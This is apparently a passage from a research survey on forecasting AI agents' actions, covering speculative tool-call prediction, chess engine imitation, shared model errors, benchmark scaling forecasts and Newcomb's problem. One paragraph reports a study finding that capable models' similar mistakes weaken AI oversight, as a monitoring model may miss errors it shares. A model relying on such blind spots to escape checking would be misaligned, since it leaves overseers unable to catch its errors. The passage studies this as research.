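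Newer speculators were not always more accurate. With memory, GPT-5.4 nano was right 30.3% of the time on τ²-bench, more often than the larger GPT-5.4 mini (24.2%) or GPT-4.1 mini (19.9%). On HotpotQA, it was right only 23.4% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4 mini (32.8%) or GPT-4.1 mini (27.5%).

These accuracies are high enough to save time. Li and colleagues calculate that speculation is worthwhile above about 5% accuracy, because a call to the speculator costs 10 to 70 times less than a call to the agent. Knowing what the agent will do next requires higher accuracy, since a forecast with 20% accuracy is wrong four times out of five.

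### Larger predictors and trained ones

In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and varied the size of the model predicting its actions. Whenever the agent was about to call a tool, they gave the predictor the same history and had it write the next call without reasoning first. They report *Hit@1*, the share of steps on which the predictor's single guess matches the agent's action. A hit required the same tool and exactly the same arguments, the inputs passed to the tool, such as a search query or an order number.

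The table shows results for two agents with 4 billion parameters. τ-bench is an earlier version of the customer-service test, and MuSiQue consists of questions that need several searches.

| Agent | Predictor | Hit@1 on τ-bench (airline) | Hit@1 on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | The agent itself | 37.2% | 25.3% |
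| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 21.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 32.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | The agent itself | 44.1% | 27.4% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that an agent is its own best off-the-shelf predictor. But the agent is the largest model in each comparison, so its lead could come from general ability rather than an advantage specific to predicting itself. A different model with 4 billion parameters would have been a useful control.

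*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a larger target. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-32B predicted its own calls exactly 79.2% of the time, and Qwen3-4B did so 59.0% of the time. The figures were 29.6% and 16.1% on HotpotQA, and 10.9% and 5.6% on GAIA, a set of difficult research questions. This comparison has the same weakness, since Qwen3-4B has one-eighth as many parameters as the target. But it shows that a small model can predict a much larger agent's calls exactly more than half the time on a task with regular procedures.

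Training made a bigger difference than size in Ji and colleagues' experiments. They first trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs and on examples of the next call, then alternated between rewarding it for solving tasks and for predicting its own calls. Its average Hit@1 over five tests rose from 29.1% to 44.1% after the first stage and to 61.2% after the second. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average rose from 33.2% to 48.9% and then 66.3%, with a high of 79.4% on the retail half of τ-bench.

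These gains don't show how well someone could predict the original agent, because training changed the agent too. A model that learns to solve tasks in a more standard way becomes easier for any predictor to forecast. This could have happened even though average task success barely changed, since an agent can become more regular without becoming more successful. Ji and colleagues also trained only the agent, not the smaller outside predictors. A trained Qwen3-0.6B might have closed much of the gap, since clones of models that give single answers improve when they get more of those answers.

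Some of the ability to predict actions carried over to new kinds of task. After Qwen3-4B was trained only on search questions, its Hit@1 (how often its top guess was right) rose from 35.6% to 45.6% on airline tasks and from 39.7% to 50.1% on retail tasks. But its success at doing the tasks itself fell, from 21.6% to 17.6% on airline tasks and from 36.4% to 29.8% on retail tasks.

### Which actions are easier, and what counts as a match

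An agent that does online research mostly alternates between searching and opening pages. In Zhong, Lu and colleagues' *DualSpec* (2026), the agent's choice of page was easier to predict than the wording of its searches. An agent opens one of the few pages it has just found, but it can phrase a search in many ways. The agents also wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as many reasoning tokens before a search as before opening a page.

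The best cheap predictor depended on the action. A small model that reasoned first came closer to the target's search queries than the large model did without reasoning, but the large model more often chose the same page to open as the target. A predictor could therefore save money by skipping the reasoning when the next action is likely to be a page visit.

An agent's choice of tool is usually much easier to predict than the arguments. Bai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B guess its next tool call immediately after the first token of its reasoning. Across five tests, it named the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time but got every argument right only 7.6% to 83.9% of the time. The 99.6% means little because it came from HotpotQA, where the agent had only one tool. The 74.6% is more impressive, since it came from τ²-bench, which has about 30 tools.

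On GAIA, where there were only two tools to choose from, the model named the right tool 98.3% of the time but wrote the right arguments only 7.6% of the time. With 80% of its reasoning available, it got the arguments exactly right 61.0% of the time, and with all of it, 97.5%. The model evidently chooses the query as it reasons, so a predictor that sees only the start has to guess the query before the agent has chosen it.

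The exact-match rule also rejects guesses that would have been just as good. Ye and colleagues give the example of two searches, "List of Nobel laureates in physics 1970s" and "1970s Nobel Prize Physics winners list", which count as a complete miss under the rule. They found that stronger speculators often scored lower on HotpotQA, which they attribute to stronger models writing more varied and specific queries.

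A softer rule would give partial credit. When training their agent, Ji and colleagues used F1, the measure described earlier, to score each argument by the words it shared with the real one. Ignoring capital letters, the two Nobel searches share four words, out of six in one and seven in the other, which gives an F1 of 8/13, or 0.62. Two order numbers that differ by one digit would correctly score zero, but word overlap can also give too much credit. A search for the winners of the 1970s would share almost every word with a search for the winners of the 1980s.

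Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that many inexact queries do no harm. When a small model wrote all the searches for an agent built on MiroThinker, a research model with 72 billion parameters, the agent still answered 63.1% of the 103 GAIA questions correctly, the same as without the small model. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when the small model instead chose which pages to open. With so few questions, the seven-point gap could be partly chance, but an agent built on Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, scoring 29.1% when the small model wrote the searches and 22.3% when it chose the pages. Equal accuracy doesn't show that an agent found the same pages or gave the same answers as it did without the small model.

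How closely a guess must match the agent's action depends on what the forecast is for. A system that makes the predicted call early and reuses the result needs the arguments to match, because otherwise the agent would get the result of a different call. Forecasting whether an agent will contact a customer requires only the right tool, and forecasting leaks requires the right recipient of a message but not its exact wording.

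Exact scores are also hard to judge without a noise ceiling. Anyone with access to the agent can estimate the ceiling by stopping the agent at a sample of steps and rerunning each one several times.

The format of a call can also affect accuracy. Qwen3.5-35B normally writes its tool calls in XML. When Bai and colleagues made it guess early in that format, it named the right tool only 4.5% of the time, even though 97% of its guesses were valid calls. It tended to name the tool it would need at the end of the task rather than the one it would use next. A forecaster could have wrongly concluded from the low score that the agent was unpredictable.

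### Ten steps in a row

Forecasting a whole run is much harder than forecasting its next step. If each step is predicted with 55% accuracy, independently of the others, the chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The 55% in chess came from three guesses per move, so this is the chance that the real ten-move sequence is among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidates. A single predicted sequence would be right even less often.

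| Accuracy per step | Source | 3 steps in a row | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | GPT-4.1 mini with memory, τ²-bench | 0.8% | 0.03% | 1 in 10 million |
| 37.2% | Qwen3-4B predicting itself, τ-bench | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 55% | GPT-5 with three guesses, chess | 17% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 79.4% | Trained Qwen3.5-4B predicting itself, τ-bench | 50% | 32% | 10% |

A predictor would need 93.3% accuracy per step to get ten steps in a row right half the time. In these tests, only Qwen3-32B had exact-match scores that high, and only after reading nearly all of its own reasoning.

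The calculation also assumes that the predictor sees the true history before each guess. The systems described here meet this assumption because they replace every wrong guess with the agent's real action and its result. A forecaster predicting all ten steps in advance must also supply the environment's replies, as the speculator did on τ²-bench. After one wrong step, the remaining forecasts may describe a situation the agent never reaches.

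Steps are not really independent, and this can make the true figure much higher or lower. Suppose that half of all runs are routine, with an accuracy of 90% at every step, and half are erratic, with 20%. The average is still 55%, but the chance of ten in a row is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ = 17.4%,

about 70 times the simple estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the routine runs. Now suppose instead that every run has five easy steps at 90% and five hard ones at 20%. The average is again 55%, but the chance of ten in a row is 0.9⁵ × 0.2⁵, or 0.02%, which is less than a tenth of the simple estimate.

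With real agents, prediction accuracy varies both between runs and within them. On HotpotQA, Li and colleagues' speculator with memory was right on 34.6% of steps in runs that ended in a correct answer and 18.5% in runs that failed. They suggest that failing agents explore more erratically. This difference alone only slightly raises the chance of three correct guesses in a row, from 2.5% to 3.0%, but runs probably also differ in ways that success and failure don't capture. Within runs on WebArena, accuracy was 56% for the first step the speculator predicted, more than twice the average of 23.7%, and dropped as the agent moved from general navigation to clicking on particular elements.

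Because runs vary, a streak of correct guesses also helps predict whether the next guess will be right. In the example with routine and erratic runs, a forecaster who has been right nine times in a row is almost certainly watching a routine run, so the chance of being right again is about 90% rather than 55%. The same effect can make a predictor seem more accurate than it is. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) points out that speculative decoding reaches the later positions in a draft mostly on easy tokens, so acceptance rates there are higher than they would be on typical text. The paper corrects for this by comparing tokens about which the target model is equally uncertain.

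Average accuracy over all steps can't distinguish these cases. Someone who needs to forecast whole runs should divide recorded runs into stretches of the required length and count how many stretches the predictor gets entirely right without seeing the agent's actions along the way.

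## Whether a weaker predictor can forecast a stronger system

GPT-4.1 mini correctly predicted at most 27.5% of GPT-5.4's actions, even with a memory of earlier tasks. It may have scored low for practical reasons, such as having to guess a customer's reply. But some people argue that a weaker system can't predict a stronger one even in principle. If they are right, weaker predictors will fall further behind as frontier models improve.

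### The argument from better play

Uncertainty about what a more intelligent system will do is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all of its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result.

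Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people who predict without the help of a machine. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn the best move in every position, so no program can outplay them. The argument also rules out only predicting every move exactly, which leaves open how many moves a weaker player could get right.

For questions that have a correct answer, the same reasoning gives an exact limit. Wherever a forecast matches the target's answer, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in task accuracy must come from questions on which they differ. Therefore

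fidelity ≤ 1 − |A_T − A_S|,

where A_T is the target's task accuracy and A_S is how often the surrogate's forecasts would be correct if someone submitted them as answers. If the target is right 90% of the time and the forecasts would be right 60% of the time, fidelity can't exceed 70%.

Other causes of disagreement can matter more than a difference in accuracy. Krishna and colleagues' BoolQ target and one copy of it agreed on only 72.5% of questions, although their accuracies would have allowed agreement on up to 91%. Because BoolQ answers are yes or no, the copy, though less accurate than the target, must have been right in a third of the disagreements.

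### What a weaker predictor can still forecast

A forecaster can sometimes predict who will win a game without predicting the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur would guess the same next move for either player but would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't predict which turns a local friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will reach the airport. Both forecasts require knowing what the other person wants and that they are good at getting it.

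Arbital also describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities a person would assign to Deep Blue's moves. In any single position, the person would forecast both players identically. Over a whole game, RandomBlue eventually blunders and Deep Blue wins. If RandomBlue has a 1% chance of a serious blunder on each move, it has a 33% chance of at least one in 40 moves. Likewise, a surrogate with well-calibrated probabilities for single steps can do much worse than its target over a long task, and so mispredict the result.

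A system can also be unpredictable without being skilled. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that an opponent who moves at random is hard to predict, but that one can confidently expect to beat them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a system less competent than a human could still surprise people by looking for solutions where they have difficulty looking.

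The argument doesn't limit the prediction of habits and errors. Knowing that a model will refuse questions about weapons, prefer the option listed first, or make a particular mistake doesn't give a predictor the model's other abilities. But to forecast a model's correct answer to a hard math problem, a surrogate has to produce that answer, either by solving the problem or by having already learned the answer.

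### Three ways to be weaker

A "weaker" predictor may be less capable at the task, use less compute for each prediction, or have less information about the target. A reader of *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. That person may be a poor chess player, but has complete information about the program and spends far more time predicting each move than Deep Blue spends choosing it.

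The same distinctions explain some results that seem contradictory. GPT-4o was more capable than Llama 3.1 70B but predicted Llama's answers less accurately than Llama itself did, perhaps because it lacked information contained in Llama's weights. Levy and colleagues' small forecasters were less capable than GPT-5.4 and used far less compute, but they usually beat it at forecasting because they had trained on the target's behavior. When GPT-4.1 mini forecast GPT-5.4's actions, it was at a disadvantage in capability, compute and information about the target.

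Training can make a predictor capable even if it uses little compute per prediction. The forecaster does a large amount of computation once, stores what it can of the results in a network's weights, and then needs little compute for each prediction. This is called amortization. It is consistent with the argument about Deep Blue, since a network that learns to predict a strong player's moves also becomes a stronger player.

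### Learning a chess engine's moves

Chess is a good test because the best engines are far better than any human, and researchers can label millions of positions with an engine's choices. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained networks at Google DeepMind to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest public chess engine. Stockfish searches through possible continuations before it moves, and the networks had to predict the result without searching.

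The researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. Given a position and one candidate move, a network predicts which of 128 equal ranges Stockfish's estimate falls in. To choose a move, it does this for every legal move, about 29 in an average position, and picks the one with the highest expected value.

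| Player | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 2007 |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 2224 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 100% by definition | 2706 |

About 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training data. Even if the largest network got all of those right, it must have matched Stockfish on at least 64% of the new positions.

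The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points. The largest network is rated 407 points below the engine it imitates, so it should score only about 9% against that engine. In a 40-move game, a network with 69.4% agreement departs from Stockfish's choice about 12 times. Most of those moves may be nearly as good, but one bad move can lose the game. Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that a single tactical blunder could explain most of its losses to other programs.

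On average, Stockfish took 1,525 milliseconds per position, 27 times as long as the largest network, which took 57. They ran on different kinds of hardware, so this compares time rather than compute. Producing the labels would have taken a single processor about 8,680 days, or nearly 24 years. The network saves 1.47 seconds per position, so it would need about 510 million predictions to recover that time, not counting the time spent on training. That is close to the number of labeled positions, as it was for the language models discussed earlier.

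The networks also had richer labels than someone copying a closed language model usually gets. In a smaller experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, networks that learned Stockfish's value for every move agreed with its choice 63.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for networks that learned only which move it chose. Part of the difference came from having more training examples, but the networks that saw only choices still played worse when all had the same number. The researchers suspect that training them on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close this gap.

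The amount of training data also matters a great deal. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network Ruoss and colleagues used, matched Stockfish's top move 58.5% of the time when trained on up to 500 million examples, but only 30.3% of the time when trained on much less data.

### Later results in chess

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network, with about 270 million parameters, only on moves chosen by Stockfish 16. They tested it against the newer Stockfish 17, so some disagreement may reflect differences between the engines. The network matched Stockfish 17's top move on 56.3% of ordinary positions. Its Lichess rating in bullet, a very fast form of chess, was 1550, higher than 48.5% of players' ratings. A predictor can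 therefore match more than half of a superhuman engine's moves and still play only about as well as an average online player.

The agreement rate depended heavily on the kind of position.

| Positions | Top move matches Stockfish's | Move is among Stockfish's top ten | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles from ordinary games | 70.5% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Ordinary test positions | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
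| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 22.7% | 88.8% | 96.5% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 2.0% | 13.8% | 90.2% |

Puzzles usually have only one good move, so a competent network and a strong engine will often agree on it. At the start of a game, many moves are reasonable, and skill doesn't determine which one a player picks, so the network's low score on shuffled starts doesn't necessarily mean it chose badly. Its high top-ten score there means little either, because Stockfish and the network effectively choose among about 12 moves. On the artificial boards, the network usually still followed the rules but could barely predict Stockfish's moves.

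Stronger networks have since been built, but playing well is a different goal from predicting another engine's moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network with about 240 million parameters that outplayed DeepMind's largest network using one-thirtieth of the compute per move. It learned not from Stockfish but from games that another engine had played against itself, using a network of about 100 million parameters and examining 600 positions per move. A network with 6 million parameters, looking only at the current position, predicted that engine's moves with 59.3% accuracy. At that size, doubling the network added about 1.5 points. Even if every later doubling added as much, reaching 90% would take about 20 doublings, or a network roughly a million times larger.

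Ratings can also be misleading. *CHSM8* (2026) tested DeepMind's networks against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The 136-million-parameter network was rated 2584 and the larger one 2505, although the smaller network had agreed less with full-strength Stockfish in the original tests.

### Whether stronger targets are harder to predict

Separating the effects of the target's strength and the predictor's requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Ruoss and colleagues did each in chess. With the target fixed, increasing the network's size thirtyfold raised agreement by 5.2 points. In another experiment, they kept the network at 9 million parameters and strengthened Stockfish by giving it more time per move. They trained and tested each network on labels made with the same time limit.

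| Stockfish's time per legal move | Network's agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 62.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 62.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 62.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 63.0% |

Giving Stockfish ten times as much thinking time did not make its moves any harder to predict. The extra time may have had opposing effects, helping the engine find deeper moves that the network missed but also making its choices more consistent. The experiment covers only a modest range of strength, and the researchers don't say how many rating points the extra time added.

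Human players are much weaker than Stockfish but not easier to predict. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) predicted people's moves in online games with Maia-3, a network whose inputs are the current and recent positions and both players' ratings. The 79-million-parameter version predicted 57.1% of moves correctly, a new record. DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network predicted Stockfish's moves more accurately. The comparison is rough because the test positions differed and the human games left out the first ten moves. Still, two people with the same rating often make different moves in the same position, and a predictor whose only information about them is their ratings cannot tell which move each will make.

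Specialized training also mattered more than general ability. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters predicted 55.4% of the human moves, while GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters, predicted 53.7%.

Language models have not had such a clean test, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in training, style and safety rules as well as ability. A change in fidelity could come from any of these. Mazeika and colleagues' formula predicted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones, so greater ability can accompany more regular choices.

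### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

If a surrogate makes the same mistakes as its target, it can predict them without special knowledge of the target. For example, a target might answer 90% of two-option questions correctly and a surrogate 80%. They would agree on 74% of the questions if their errors were independent, but on 90% if the surrogate made every error the target made.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce. Their score is

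κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. They calculate both from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, and two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

For example, if two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and they choose the same wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A κ of 0 would mean that they agree no more often than independent models would.

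Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They consider this dangerous for AI oversight, because a model that checks another's work may miss the errors it would make itself. The same trend is useful for forecasting, because one model's mistakes become a better guide to another's.

The finding that capable models resemble each other is less useful if the surrogate is much weaker than the target, because it doesn't imply that a small, cheap model makes a frontier model's mistakes. A small model will also make many errors that the target doesn't, and nobody can tell from its answer alone whether the target would make the same error. The finding would help most if cheap models became about as capable as the targets on the questions of interest.

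Several models together can be more informative than a single model. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) found that models' confidence on one question often predicts their confidence on another. They used 60 combinations of models and prompts to learn these relationships for 872 film reviews, then ran a new target, Falcon-7B, on 30 of the reviews. Those 30 results predicted its answers to the other 842 with 92% agreement. The target's correct answers are easy to predict on film reviews, so predicting the correct label for every review might have scored about as well. The method can also fail when the target doesn't follow the other models' patterns. For example, patterns learned from the BERT family transferred poorly to other families.

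### Forecasting an average from smaller models

Developers often use small models to forecast how well a larger one will score on a benchmark before they pay to train it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this with Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the pass rate on 128 school math problems, meaning the average chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They then fitted the formula

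−log(pass rate) = E + K / C^α,

where C is the compute used to train the model and the other three letters are constants. As compute grows, the last term shrinks and the pass rate rises toward a limit set by E.

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to models that used less compute and predicted the performance of the one that used the most. The forecasts were useful only when the largest fitted model had used at least about one-hundredth of the target's compute. With one attempt per problem, the error then leveled off at about 10% of −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

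Schaeffer and colleagues also related the pass rate to the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. The constants in this version stayed stable even when they were fitted to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other versions. It also requires the target's probabilities for those solutions, so it can't forecast the pass rate of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

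A small model can help forecast results on problems it can't solve. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition math was mostly noise, and even fell while larger models improved. They measured the probability the small model assigned to a frontier model's reasoning, giving more weight to the parts the frontier model was most confident about. Across six benchmarks, this measure predicted the scores of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

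Koh and colleagues trained their small and large models on the same amount of text, so the largest target used about 32 times as much compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude more. This is within the range where Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasts worked. Koh and colleagues' method also needs some scores from the larger model to fit the curve, although a curve fitted on one training dataset also worked for another.

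These methods predict averages, not a model's answer to a particular prompt. Knowing a model's average score or refusal rate isn't enough to identify which questions it will miss or refuse.

### Which frontier models have served as targets

GPT-5.4 is the most thoroughly tested of the recent closed models. Small models have forecast the scores and preferences it gives as a judge and the tool calls it makes as an agent. Researchers have also tried to predict the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the preferences of GPT-5.1, and how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 show certain kinds of behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 was used only to predict other models.

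None of these experiments used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as the target. Levy and colleagues tested their forecasters only on small open models. An outsider could repeat the black-box experiments on the newest models by training the same surrogate on the same number of answers from each model generation. If fidelity relative to the noise ceiling were lower for newer generations, that would be evidence that newer models are harder to predict, but not that their greater ability is the reason.

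## What accuracy a Newcomb-style predictor needs

In the experiments described so far, the target had nothing to gain or lose from the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment by the physicist William Newcomb, an agent's payoff depends on what a predictor expected it to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he asks the reader to imagine a being whose predictions deserve enormous confidence.

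The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor had already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this except the prediction.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
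|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever prediction was made. But if the predictor is accurate, agents who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that evidence. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act can cause.

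### The threshold for taking one box

Let a be the chance that the predictor expected one box if the agent takes one, and b the chance that it expected one box if the agent takes both. The expected payoffs are then

one box: a × $1,000,000

both boxes: b × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take one box whenever a − b > 0.001, where a is the probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box, and b is that probability if it takes both. If the predictor has the same accuracy R for both kinds of agent, then a = R and b = 1 − R, so the condition becomes R > 50.05%. At 60% accuracy, taking one box yields $600,000 on average and taking both yields $401,000.

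The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible sum. In general, a − b must exceed the visible sum divided by the hidden prize. If the hidden prize were $10,000, the predictor would need 55% accuracy, and if it were $2,000, the predictor would need 75%.

Nozick thought that the predictor had to be almost certainly right for the puzzle to be compelling, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts this and thinks many people would take one box even then. Neal also describes an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. The visible box held 20 points and the other held 250 or none. The participants heard that 92% of people who took one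 box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 participants, 65% took one box.

The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. That gives a − b = 0.41, about five times the 0.08 needed with these prizes. The true figure is probably lower, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

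### Why overall accuracy can mislead

If 90% of agents take one box, a predictor that always forecasts "one box" is right 90% of the time. It also fills the opaque box for everyone, so a and b are both 1. Agents then get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both if the agent knows the box is always full.

A predictor can also be less accurate than the majority baseline and still give agents a strong reason to take one box. Neal considers a population in which 80% of people belong to a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group where 55% do. The table adds two predictors for the population in which 90% take one box.

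| Share who take one box | Predictor | Overall accuracy | a | b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always "one box" | 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | Weak but informative | 61% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15% | Always "two boxes" | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | Each group's more common choice | 87% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 15% | Adjusted to be equally accurate for both choices | 77% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

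Using the two groups raises overall accuracy only from 85% to 87%, but it raises a − b from 0 to 0.63. If a predictor beats the majority baseline, its a − b is at least as large as the share of the gap between the baseline and 100% that it closes. Reuter and Schulze's weak predictor of ChatGPT's refusals closed 22% of that gap, so its a − b would be at least 0.22, more than 200 times the Newcomb threshold.

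These values describe a population, whereas the agent has to use its own beliefs. Neal shows how much they can differ with a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. Suppose participants know that 80% of people choose alike, but not whether the majority takes one box or two, and that the predictor fills all the opaque boxes if most people take one. A participant who starts out undecided between the two possibilities and feels typical should treat their own choice as a clue to the majority's. After taking one box, the chance that most people do the same is

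(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

For this participant, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, even though the predictor can't distinguish between any two people. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. But the opaque box contains the same thing for everyone, so people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more than people who take one. Neal uses this case to argue that it is a mistake to treat one's choice as evidence.

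### Whether it matters how the prediction is made

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes no matter how accurate the predictor is. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, because the choice can't change what the predictor has already done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the recommendation stays the same even if the prediction is certain to be right. Defenders of the theory concede that one-boxers end up richer but reply that the problem rewards irrational behavior. They can also accept that, before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box.

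Neal argues that causal decision theory gives a different answer if the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, someone deciding what to do can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. A simulated participant's choice does cause the box to be filled. With an even chance of being either, taking one box gains

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

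By the same reasoning, a chance of about 0.1% of being the simulation would be enough to justify taking only one box. The argument assumes that a simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets. It doesn't apply to a simple surrogate, such as a classifier that reads a few features, because nobody deliberating about the boxes could suspect that they were that classifier. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is of this kind.

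In functional decision theory, the right choice depends on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome. If the predictor computes the same function, the prediction and the choice must match, just as two working calculators give the same sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this relation subjunctive dependence. An agent that reasons this way takes one box when the predictor simulates it.

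The theory ignores other correlations. In a standard example called the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of that person's decision function.

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most predictors would resemble the lesion more than a simulation. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or it might paint the transparent box the agent's favorite color, expecting the agent to find it hard to leave behind. Neither method runs anything like the agent's decision function, so functional decision theory would apparently recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation, since the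 intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

MacAskill then imagines changing a lesion-like process in tiny steps until it becomes a predictor that simulates the agent. At some point, a minute physical change would have to switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. It is also unclear what makes two processes run the same function. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't may be computing something different or just using different notation. MacAskill argues that only a choice of interpretation could settle this.

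Abram Demski, who defends the theory, replied to these objections in comments on MacAskill's essay. Demski doubts that an agent should take one box when the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Even then, the prediction may depend to some extent on the agent's decision. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it influenced how they choose. If one of these readers decided differently, the others might too, but a shift of 10% may be too small to change the prediction.

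Demski's reply to the objection about tiny changes is that any theory that compares expected values has switching points. This is only partly convincing, because switching points usually fall where two options are nearly equal in value, so it hardly matters which one the theory recommends. In MacAskill's sequence, the advantage of taking one box seems to jump from −$1,000 to as much as $999,000. The fairy tale suggests a better answer, which is to treat dependence as a matter of degree. If a different decision would change the chance of a full box by d, taking one box is better when d exceeds 0.001, and the two options are worth the same when d equals 0.001. However, nobody has given a general way to calculate d. Demski accepts that defining such dependence is a serious problem but thinks causal decision theory ultimately faces it too. Demski also argues that we need facts about which computation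 is running anyway, for example to decide whether an organism is suffering.

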